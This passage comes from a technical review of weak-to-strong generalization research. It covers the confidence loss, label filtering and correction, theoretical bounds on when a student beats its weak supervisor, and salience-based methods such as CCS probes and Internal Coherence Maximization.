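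Simplified mathematical models show the same order of events. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) finds that with plentiful data, the student corrects labels early in training but can deteriorate if training continues. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the student learns the task before it picks up its teacher's errors, although stopping early cannot recover anything the teacher could not represent. Theorists have also offered explanations other than early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists two, greater capacity and stronger regularization, and examines whether the student needs any such advantage over its teacher.

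### The confidence loss

If a student starts out with good judgement and loses it by fitting wrong labels, it may help to let the student overrule labels that it confidently disagrees with. Burns and colleagues did this by adding a term to the training loss:

L = (1 − α) × CE(student's prediction, weak label) + α × CE(student's prediction, student's own verdict)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a prediction that differs from its target. The student's prediction is a probability, such as 0.9 that an answer is correct. Its verdict is 1 if that probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much the verdict counts. Over the first fifth of training, α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and from 0 to 0.5 for the others.

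Adding the two terms has the same effect as training on a single target that mixes the weak label with the verdict:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × verdict

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 0.3 probability of being correct, the student gives it 0.9, the threshold is 0.5 and α is 0.75. The student's 0.9 is above the threshold, so it rounds to 1 and the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Plain training would pull the student towards 0.3, and so towards changing its answer, but the confidence loss keeps the target close to the student's original 0.9. If the student had given the answer 0.4, that would round to 0 and the target would be 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which would push the student's probability further below the threshold.

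Once α reaches 0.5, the mixed target can no longer favour the supervisor's answer over the student's. For the largest students this happens after about 13% of training. The weak labels therefore have most of their influence early, when the student is learning what the task is. After that, training mainly reinforces the answers the student already gives, right or wrong.

On the language tasks, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, mainly because students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. In a few cases, students agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels they had trained on. The loss also reduced overfitting. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, stopping training at the best possible point would have added only about 5 points of PGR over using the weak labels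 to decide when to stop, compared with about 15 points in plain training.

The method made smaller students slightly worse, and it had little effect or did harm when student and supervisor were close in size. It also failed on some datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels, presumably because it reinforced the student's bad judgement. The version Burns and colleagues used is practical only for questions with a few possible answers, and it has no obvious equivalent for a task like writing an essay. It sets the threshold so that half the examples in each batch count as "yes", which suits their balanced datasets but would need adjusting elsewhere.

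In its replication, EleutherAI found only weak evidence that the confidence loss helps. The loss beat plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI estimates that its models are in the size range where Burns and colleagues also saw little effect, so the two results are compatible.

### Writing the label into the prompt

A much stronger model may be better at predicting its supervisor than any of these students were. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by telling the student, in every prompt, whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct, and then asking for the student's opinion. The student could match every label by repeating what it had been told.

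| Training method | Average PGR, label in the prompt | Typical PGR, original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.002 | About 0.2 |
| Confidence loss | 0.046 | About 0.8 |

With plain fine-tuning, the students gained almost nothing over their supervisors, although they had as much relevant knowledge as before. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but the results varied so much that the average of 0.046 is hard to distinguish from zero. One likely reason is that the loss reinforces the student's current predictions, which are copies of the supervisor's if the student has learned to imitate it before α becomes large.

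The test is artificial, since no developer would put the label in the prompt. But it shows that a student can have the right knowledge and still fail to use it when copying is easier. It doesn't address how easily models can predict human supervisors, which is important for applying any of these results.

### When the two models make different mistakes

Outside such artificial tests, the student's own mistakes also matter, because when both models get a question wrong, the student has no better answer of its own to favour over the supervisor's wrong label. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied this with 12 pairs of models on 15 of the language datasets, training the students with the confidence loss. They measured how similar each pair's answers were before the student was trained, correcting for the agreement that accuracy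 alone would produce.

Students improved most on tasks where their answers were least like the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between the models. Controlling for those differences weakened it to −0.35, which was still statistically significant.

Goel and colleagues sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model got them right. On questions where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the trained students were right 71.9% of the time. This is the clearest sign of elicitation, because the supervisor could not have supplied those answers. On questions where only the supervisor was right, the students were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge passing from supervisor to student, which would mean that some of the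 improvement comes from teaching. Chance may account for part of the 42.2%, since a ceiling model retrained with a different random seed would probably also get some of these questions right.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models using public leaderboard results and found that the more capable ones tend to make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. If that continues, one model's labels will be less useful for correcting another's errors.

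### Removing or correcting the wrong labels

General-purpose defences against overfitting have done little to stop students from copying. Burns and colleagues tried limiting how far training could change the model's parameters, using a loss designed for noisy labels, and adding random noise to the weak labels. The added noise made students worse at predicting the supervisor, especially early in training, but no better at the task. Keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping when accuracy reached around 70% to 80%.

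Filtering has worked better on mathematics problems, where a supervisor can attempt each question several times. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a Llama 3 8B model answer each question ten times and kept only the questions on which its answers mostly agreed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the PGR of a 70-billion-parameter student from 7% to 99%. The student's accuracy rose much less, from 75.2% to 80.3%, because only about 5.6 points separated the supervisor from the ceiling.

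Stricter filtering gave cleaner labels but eventually worse students. On the harder MATH dataset, it lowered the average difficulty of the remaining questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale and cut the share of counting and probability questions from 10.8% to 4.3%. Shi and colleagues recovered some of the lost questions by having the newly trained student answer them and keeping its consistent answers. They then trained a fresh student on the enlarged set, which raised accuracy on GSM8K to 81.5%.

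Checking whether a supervisor's answers agree with each other cannot reveal a mistake that it makes every time. These mistakes can come from a shortcut in its training data. For instance, a supervisor that has mostly seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts may label animals partly by their background. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) finds that the student's gains over its supervisor tend to shrink, and can disappear, when unusual cases such as a cow in a desert are much more or less common in the student's data than in the supervisor's. The paper's remedy is to train the student as usual and then retrain it on the examples where it is most confident. This consistently improved results across ten pairs of models, without requiring anyone to mark which examples were unusual.

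A developer can also estimate how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of question and use that estimate to correct its labels. One method that AI agents found for Wen and colleagues combines the supervisor's label with the untrained student's prediction. Suppose the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor labels B as better. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such questions, the probability that A is better becomes (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61, so the corrected label still favours A. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the probability falls to 0.21 and the corrected label favours B.

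The method estimates these error rates without any correct labels, using signs such as the supervisor's confidence and how stable the student's answers are when the prompt is reworded. It then trains the student on the corrected labels and repeats the estimate with the trained student's predictions. It reached a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences but brought no clear improvement in the production trial.

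## What conditions does the theory say are needed?

A student does better than its supervisor when the task is easier for it to learn than the supervisor's mistakes. Theorists have proved several precise versions of this claim, each for a simplified model of training. Each depends on a condition that a developer could not confirm without correct answers.

### Gain and misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), study tasks where the answer is a number, such as an essay's score. A model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the correct scores. The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's. Under certain assumptions,

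student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15. With D(f, g) standing for the average squared difference between f and g, the same inequality is

D(student, truth) ≤ D(supervisor, truth) − D(student, supervisor)

Suppose a supervisor grades handwritten essays and gives extra marks to long ones and to neat ones. The two biases are unrelated; length bias contributes 0.15 to the supervisor's error, and neatness bias contributes 0.10. The student sees only typed copies, which don't show how neat the originals were. It can learn to favour long essays but not neat ones, so the effect of handwriting averages out. The length bias remains and gives the student an error of 0.15.

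The proof is geometric. It represents every possible way of scoring the essays as a point, with similar scorings close together. The scorings that the student could learn form a region, which contains the truth but usually not the supervisor. Training moves the student to the point in this region nearest to the supervisor. The supervisor, student and truth then form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the supervisor, but the student is already as close as it can get. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

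This argument needs three assumptions. The truth must be something the student could learn. The set of scorings the student could learn must be convex, meaning that the average of any two is also in the set, so a straight path from one of them to the truth stays inside. Training must find the scoring in the set nearest to the supervisor's, which in effect takes unlimited weak labels. The argument assumes nothing about the supervisor, but if the student can represent all of the supervisor's mistakes, the misfit is zero and the inequality guarantees no improvement.

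Training a single linear layer on top of a model's fixed activations satisfies convexity, while fine-tuning the whole model generally does not. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for a student that can only come within a squared distance ε of the truth and trains on n labels. This version adds terms that scale with √ε and with 1/n^(1/4). Halving the 1/n^(1/4) terms takes 16 times as many labels.

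In their experiments, the gain was usually close to the misfit. This held roughly for a 110-million-parameter language model that learned to score essays from smaller models' labels, and it held in small simulations that deliberately broke the convexity assumption. They also used the bound to choose among eight supervisors on each of three datasets of molecular properties, picking the one with the lowest error minus misfit. This produced the best student on two datasets. On the third, the chosen student had an error of 5.0, compared with 3.8 for the best student. Some of the calculated bounds were negative, which is impossible for a squared error, so the extra terms must have been large.

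A student can also do worse than its supervisor by roughly the amount of the misfit. This happened when the researchers gave both networks very little pretraining data, which left the larger one, the student, with a worse representation than the smaller one. The size of the disagreement is therefore not enough to determine whether training helped, and a "strong" student must be defined as one with a better representation, even if it is not the larger model.

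### Other losses and calibration

Language models usually output one of a set of words or answers, and developers train them with cross-entropy instead of squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality to Bregman divergences, a family of measures that covers both cross-entropy and squared error. It also loosens the convexity assumption by averaging k student models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a related bound that does not need convexity.

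Without such assumptions, a student can also end up worse than its supervisor. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that for classification

supervisor's error − C√K ≤ student's error ≤ supervisor's error + C√K

Here C is a constant and K is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which measures how far apart their probabilities are. A student that closely imitates its supervisor can't be much better or much worse than it.

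A similar bound holds for calibration. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. On yes/no questions, the two models' calibration errors can differ by at most √(1 − e^(−K)), which is about 0.10 when K is 0.01. A model that closely imitates a badly calibrated supervisor will therefore be badly calibrated too.

Yao and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 and Pythia models that learned to tell harmless replies from harmful ones. Larger students tended to be more accurate but less well calibrated. When the researchers trained them for longer on the smallest model's labels, the students became less accurate but better calibrated, moving closer to the supervisor on both measures. The largest GPT-2 model fell below its supervisor's accuracy of 90.95%. The misfit inequality rules out a student with a higher error than its supervisor, so this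 result suggests that its assumptions can fail in ordinary fine-tuning, although accuracy is not quite the quantity it bounds.

In the essay example, the student cannot learn one bias because it never sees the handwriting. Early stopping or a shortage of labels can have a similar effect. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student has the same capacity as its teacher but too few labels to reproduce the teacher exactly.

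A student can also average out errors that come from the particular sample its teacher was trained on. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that when these errors dominate, the student's error can always fall faster than the teacher's as data and model size grow. But more weak labels do not remove a bias that the student can learn from them. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, within its own framework, that training on weak labels does not converge on the correct answers.

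### Well-labelled neighbours

The misfit inequality gives the size of an improvement but not which wrong labels a student will correct. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) addresses this for tasks with a fixed set of answers. The supervisor may leave some examples unlabelled, as a grader might skip proofs too hard to follow. The paper distinguishes pseudolabel correction, in which the student overrides wrong labels, from coverage expansion, in which it does well on kinds of examples the supervisor never labels. Both depend on an example's neighbours, other examples the student tends to treat the same way, such as paraphrases.

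Their running example is a crude rule for film reviews. The rule labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. Suppose 13 negative reviews fall into two groups of neighbours, and the student gives the same answer to every review in a group:

| Group | Labelled negative (right) | Labelled positive (wrong) | No label | Answer that fits the labels best | Result |
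|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints that the film is dull | 4 | 1 | 3 | Negative | All 8 right |
| Sarcastic praise | 0 | 2 | 3 | Positive | All 5 wrong |

One of the complaints reads "It's incredible how dull this is", so the rule mislabels it as positive. To copy that mistake, the student would have to call the whole group positive and contradict four other labels. Its training error is lower if it contradicts only the wrong label. The sarcastic reviews have no correctly labelled neighbours, so the student can copy the rule's mistakes without raising its training error, and it extends them to the unlabelled reviews.

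The groups depend on how the student represents the reviews. A student whose only input is which words a review contains could give "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative weight, and every other word a weight of zero. It would match every label, including the wrong ones, and have no basis for classifying reviews that contain neither word.

Lang and colleagues turn this into a bound with two main ingredients. One is robustness, meaning that the student gives neighbours the same answer. The other is expansion, measured by a number c. Take any large enough share of the well-labelled examples, say half. Their neighbours must include more than c times that share of the badly labelled ones. Only groups of examples that some possible student would actually get right have to meet this requirement. If the supervisor's error rate is α, a fully robust student that fits the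 labels well enough satisfies

student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α × (1 − 1.5c)

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20% of examples and the student disagrees with 20% of the labels. If c is 0.9, the student's error is at most 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.35) = 0.13, which is lower than the supervisor's. If c is 0.5, the bound is 0.25, which does not guarantee an improvement. Inconsistent answers from the student weaken the bound. At this error rate, each percentage point of examples on which the student is not robust adds two-thirds of a point to the bound.

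The strongest version assumes that unlabelled examples have both well-labelled and badly labelled neighbours, in about the usual proportions. A student that gets everything right would then disagree with 20% of the labels, so only disagreement above 20% is evidence of error. If another student disagrees with 26% and c is 1, its error on the unlabelled examples is at most (0.26 − 0.20) / (1 − 2 × 0.20) = 0.10.

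Disagreement with the labels raises Lang and colleagues' bound but lowers the bound in the misfit inequality. The difference arises because Charikar and colleagues assume the student has fitted the labels as closely as it can, so any remaining disagreement comes from mistakes in the labels that it could not learn. Lang and colleagues allow students that fit less closely, which may also disagree with some correct labels.

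The test of the theory used film reviews from IMDb. The supervisor was the same two-word rule, the student was a linear classifier on a pretrained model's representation of each review, and the neighbours were paraphrases written by language models. The student's errors below are the worst of five training runs.

| Correct answer | Supervisor's error | Measured c | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
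|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected many of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones, as the bounds had suggested it might. On reviews the rule could not label, the student's error rates were 16% and 29%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

Lang and colleagues show that a student need not be perfectly consistent, as long as it gives most examples the same answer as most of their neighbours. Even so, the theory probably suits film reviews better than proofs or code. A paraphrase rarely changes whether a review is positive, but changing one symbol can make a sound proof flawed. A student that treats similar-looking proofs alike would miss the flaw. To catch it, the student would need a representation from pretraining that groups proofs by whether their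 reasoning works.

### What pretraining has to supply

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ask how much a student model must learn in pretraining before weak labels can help it. In their mathematical model, a concept is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and learning a task means finding the task's direction. The student starts from some direction and adjusts it a little after each label.

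A random start is almost useless. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.01 with the target, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a right angle. For tasks with no simple linear or quadratic trend to follow, and a number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions, a student that starts this way makes essentially no progress, even with correct labels. Pretraining, which the model reduces to finding the direction along which unlabelled data vary most, can provide a better start. Four conditions must then hold:

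1. **Latent signal.** The unlabelled data vary enough along one direction for pretraining to detect it among the noise.
2. **Alignment with the task.** That direction is close to the one the task requires.
3. **An informative supervisor.** The supervisor's bias distorts the training updates less than the task itself guides them.
4. **A stable learning rate.** The updates are small enough that random variation between examples does not throw the student off course.

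The mathematics connects the first two. Let τ be the cosine above which training reliably pulls the student towards the truth, ρ the cosine between the main direction in the data and the task's direction, and S the strength of the signal, which grows with the number of examples. The conditions are, leaving out a small safety margin,

S > (1 + τ²) / (1 − τ²) and ρ > τ × √((S + 1) / (S − 1))

If τ is 0.5, S must be above 1.67, and ρ must be above 0.65 when S is 4 and above about 0.51 when S is 100. A clearer signal in the data makes up for somewhat poorer alignment, but ρ can never be below τ. The third condition limits the supervisor's bias to √((1 − τ)/2) times the strength of the pull towards the truth, or half that strength when τ is 0.5. The fourth sets a maximum step size, which is lower when the updates are noisier.

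When all four hold, the bound on the student's distance from the truth falls at first and then levels off at a value that depends on the supervisor's bias and the step size. Proving that the student beats its supervisor also requires showing that the supervisor is further from the truth than the student ends up. For three common types of network, the proof covers only starting points within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the truth, though starting points up to about 50 degrees away worked in simulations.

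Yao and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real models, using saved copies from different stages of pretraining as students. They used 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, supervised by models of about 1 billion parameters. The students were tested on predicting which replies people would find more helpful or less harmful. The earliest students, including roughly the first 15 Pythia copies, did not beat their supervisors. Performance rose with later copies and eventually levelled off.

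The best predictor of success was how accurately a linear probe could read the answer from the model's activations before any training on weak labels. For Pythia on harmlessness, probe accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in results, and it predicted success better than the model's pretraining loss did. But the students in this experiment were themselves linear layers on fixed activations, so it is not surprising that their results closely tracked probe accuracy. The relationship might be weaker with full fine-tuning.

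Yao and colleagues argue that pretraining is the main factor in weak-to-strong generalization for language models in practice. They acknowledge that students can also beat their supervisors without pretraining, for instance through strong regularization, so it is not a logical requirement.

### Finding a feature the model almost has

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that pretraining gives the student a smaller space to search rather than a good starting direction. For each task, pretraining has narrowed the possibilities from d dimensions to a much smaller set of s dimensions that contains the right direction, but has not identified that direction. A weak model that specialises in the task then supplies the missing information. This comes close to a mathematical definition of elicitation, since the weak model's labels select from what the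 student has already learned.

The student generates its own examples, nearly all of them within the smaller space, and the weak model scores them. Awano and Suzuki prove that the student can find the direction with a number of examples that grows roughly as s^(3/2) and does not depend on d. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions, 128 of them relevant, suitable parts of the student reached a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the target after 10,000 steps. Under standard fine-tuning on correct labels, those parts had not converged after 20 million steps.

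Standard fine-tuning also damaged what the student knew about a related task, but weak supervision did not. However, the comparison is biased towards weak supervision, because the weakly supervised student could choose its own examples, while the student given standard fine-tuning had to learn from examples spread across all 1,024 dimensions. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the choice of examples.

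The accuracy the theorem guarantees on the target task is limited by how accurately the weak model has learned the direction, so the theorem also does not show that the student corrects the weak model's mistakes on that task. The student surpasses the weak model in a broader sense, because it learns the task while keeping other abilities that the specialized weak model lacks. The result covers only part of the training of a two-layer network, and only tasks with a certain mathematical symmetry.

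### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the best

All these accounts require the supervisor's labels to carry some information about the task, which might suggest choosing the most accurate supervisor available. Li and Cai show why this can be the wrong choice. They assume squared error and a student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels, as when training a linear layer on fixed activations. In the simplest case, the supervisor's error splits into a part that the student inherits and a part that it filters out:

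student's error = error with correct labels + inherited part

gain over the supervisor = filtered part − error with correct labels

If the student could learn the task perfectly from correct labels, the gain equals the filtered part, which is the misfit. In the essay example, the student inherits the length bias and filters out the handwriting bias. Compare the original supervisor with one who cares more about handwriting and less about length:

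| Supervisor | Supervisor's error | Inherited (length) | Filtered out (handwriting) | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Cares more about handwriting | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The second supervisor is less accurate but produces the better student. If the student had an error of 0.12 even when trained on correct labels, training it on the original supervisor's labels would give it an error of 0.27, and the developer would do better to use that supervisor directly.

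The same problem arises when a developer combines several supervisors. If the developer weights each one by the accuracy of its own predictions, a supervisor with large errors can be nearly excluded, even when the student would have filtered those errors out. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no structure, but only 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai leave open how often this happens in practice, but their result is consistent with Goel and colleagues' finding that students gain more from supervisors that make different mistakes.

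### Checking the conditions without correct labels

A developer can observe the supervisor's labels and the student's predictions, but these may not be enough to tell whether training helped. Li and Cai give an example with three features, u, z and v, each of which is +1 or −1 at random. The student can use u and z but not v. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v, so the student learns to predict 2u + z. Now consider two possible truths:

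| Correct answer | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The student is worse than its supervisor in the first case and better in the second. But the questions, the weak labels and the student's predictions are the same in both, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two cases.

Some of the other conditions are easier to check:

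| Condition | Can a developer check it without correct labels? |
|---|---|
| The student disagrees with its supervisor | Yes, by comparing their predictions on new examples |
| The set of possible students is convex | Yes, from the training method |
| The student gives neighbours the same answer | Yes, for example by testing it on paraphrases |
| The student could represent the correct answers | No |
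| Wrong labels have enough well-labelled neighbours | No, because this requires knowing which labels are wrong |
| The pretraining data contain a strong signal | Yes in the mathematical model, but language models have no agreed equivalent |
| The signal is aligned with the task | No, and a probe that tests for it needs correct labels |
| The supervisor's bias is small enough | No |
| The learning rate is stable | Partly, since unstable training is visible, but the exact limit depends on the task |

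Even with correct labels, Lang and colleagues could only approximate the check on neighbours, because finding the worst case among all the relevant groups of examples is computationally intractable.

Correct labels for a small sample can settle some of these questions. In Li and Cai's simulations, it took about 175 correct labels to tell whether training would help in each of two unrelated cases, with a 10% chance of any mistake. For 256 unrelated cases, it took 749. When the cases were duplicates of one another, 100 to 110 labels were enough, regardless of the number of cases. These numbers depend on how large the gains are and how noisy the labels are, so they do not carry over to language models. For the related problem of weighting several supervisors, Li and Cai prove that the number of correct labels needed grows at most with the number of supervisors, not with the size of the student's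 representation.

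## Must the model already represent the concept prominently?

In theory, weak labels work only if pretraining has already given the student a suitable representation of the task. Experimenters usually discuss this requirement in terms of salience. A concept is salient when a model represents it so prominently that, after training, the model tends to rely on it rather than on another concept that fits the same data. For example, a model may represent both whether a film review is favourable and whether it is long. If the favourable reviews in a small training set all happen to be long, the labels fit both concepts, and the trained model is likely to rely on the more salient one.

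### Measuring salience

The simplest way to measure this is to test how well the model does the task before fine-tuning. A zero-shot prompt only describes the task, while a few-shot prompt adds some solved examples. Burns and colleagues tried both on seven of their language tasks, with correct labels in the examples. Most of their models did poorly, but accuracy rose steeply with size, and for the largest models, prompting with five examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. Accuracy fell when a weak model supplied the labels in the prompt, but for the largest models, prompting still roughly matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than both.

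Burns and colleagues suspect that these results overstate how well prompting works, because the pretraining data may have included similar questions. A low score can also mislead, because a base model may represent a concept well but fail to identify what kind of answer the prompt calls for.

A linear probe avoids the problem of answer format by reading the answer from the model's activations. Burns and colleagues' probes, trained on correct labels, averaged 72% accuracy, 10 points below fine-tuning on the same labels, so the models did not represent most of these concepts in a fully linear way. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on weak labels and trained new probes on correct ones. These probes reached 78%, which closed 60% of the gap, and clearly beat the answers the models gave after training on weak labels.

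Flawed labels therefore made the right answers easier to read from the activations, even though the model's outputs did not fully reflect this. The 78% result required correct labels for the final probe as well as weak supervision. Burns and colleagues suggest that developers could use weak labels to make a concept more prominent, then find it with a simpler probing method.

An accurate probe shows that a concept is available in a model's activations, but not that it is more prominent than others. One measure of prominence is the share of variation in the activations that a feature accounts for, and easy features usually account for more. According to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), an easy feature dominated a network's representations even when the network had been trained on a harder feature first.

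### Raising salience with unlabelled text

If salience matters, raising it should improve results, and further training on relevant text can raise it without labels. For example, a language model trained on online reviews comes to represent sentiment prominently. Burns and colleagues call this approach generative fine-tuning and tried it on reward modelling, the task with the poorest recovery. Before using any weak labels, they trained the student to predict the text of the chats and all the candidate replies, ignoring which replies people had preferred.

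This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. Also stopping training at the best point, which can't be identified without correct answers, brought PGR to about 30% to 40%, comparable to the results on language tasks and chess.

The gain may not be due to salience alone. People or stronger models may have written some of the replies in the text, and the student could have learned from them what a good reply looks like. The text did not directly reveal people's preferences, though, because it also included the replies they had ranked worst.

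### Probes trained without labels

Removing the labels altogether is a harder test of salience, because only the prompt and the model's own representations can then determine which concept a method finds. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a well-known method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and runs the model on both. A probe reads the activations and gives each text a probability of being true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

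loss = (p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + (the smaller of p(yes) and p(no))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalises giving both answers a substantial probability. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives them 1 and 0, the loss is zero.

A probe that tracks the truth would have a low loss, but *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes/no property of the questions. Suppose a probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 when the question has an even number of words and 0 otherwise, and gives "No" the opposite. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero on every question. The probe that training finds depends on what is prominent in the activations.

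Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Unsupervised probes normally distinguished positive reviews from negative ones well. The researchers then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each review. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%), and many probes instead detected which word had been added. The same happened when they added that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, although they may only have detected whether the same word appeared twice.

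Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the model still represented the sentiment of the reviews, but another feature was more prominent.

In a subtler test, the probes had to identify the topic of a text. The prompt showed a character named Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, yet almost half learned to give Alice's wrong answers about companies. Two simpler methods, which group the activations without CCS's consistency rule, remained accurate.

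One of these simpler methods, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction along which the activations vary most. Its predictions were generally similar to those of CCS, which suggests that the consistency rule contributes little. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated rules to have the same problem. Representing what each person believes helps a model predict text by many people, and one person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

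### Internal Coherence Maximization

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues try to overcome this problem by searching for labels that are consistent across a whole dataset. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives a set of labels the score

score = α × [log P(label 1 | all other labels) + … + log P(label n | all other labels)] − contradictions

P is the probability the base model assigns to a label when its prompt contains the other labelled examples. Contradictions are pairs of labels that break a simple rule, such as when reply A is labelled better than reply B and B is also labelled better than A. The weight α usually starts at 50.

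One of the paper's examples has four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. With invented probabilities, three ways of labelling them might score as follows:

| Labels, in order | Probability of each label given the others | 50 × sum of logs | Contradictions | Score |
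|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| All true | 0.99 | −2.0 | 2 | −4.0 |

The first set follows a single concept, harmlessness, and scores far better than the second, which mixes two opposite ones. But calling everything true scores best of all, because identical labels are so easy to predict that they outweigh the penalty for contradictions. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone did leave many contradictions, so their algorithm also removes them directly:

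1. Choose a few examples at random, typically eight, and give them random labels.
2. Pick another example, preferably one with a logical link to an example that already has a label.
3. Put the other labelled examples in the prompt and take the label that the model considers most likely.
4. If this contradicts an existing label, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keep the pair with the best score.
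5. Accept the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, accept it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
6. Repeat, sometimes returning to earlier examples, then use the finished labels to fine-tune the model or as examples in a prompt.

The search can revise earlier labels, so it does not depend heavily on the random labels it starts with. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on one task fell only moderately.

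The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other tasks.

| Task | Zero-shot | CCS probe | ICM labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: judge solutions to school maths problems | 48 | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA: judge answers that may repeat misconceptions | 60 | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca: choose the more helpful and harmless reply | 50 | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
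| Author gender: choose the blog post written by a man | About 65 | Not tested | 79.7 | 80.5 |

The reference labels are correct answers, except on Alpaca, where they come from one human annotator per example. Alpaca's test labels were the majority view of four people, so ICM predicted the majority view better than training on individual judgements did. The model can predict an author's gender far better than people can, but prompting it with human annotators' labels did not bring out its full ability. Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to train a chat assistant without human labels.

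ICM's labels worked much better than correct labels randomly corrupted to the same error rate. In the experiments with weak supervisors, by contrast, random errors usually did less harm than the supervisor's own errors. One likely reason is that ICM's errors come from the student itself and match what it would have answered anyway, so it has less to unlearn.

ICM failed on a task that Wen and colleagues designed to defeat it. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. They conclude that the method cannot elicit concepts that are not salient to the model.

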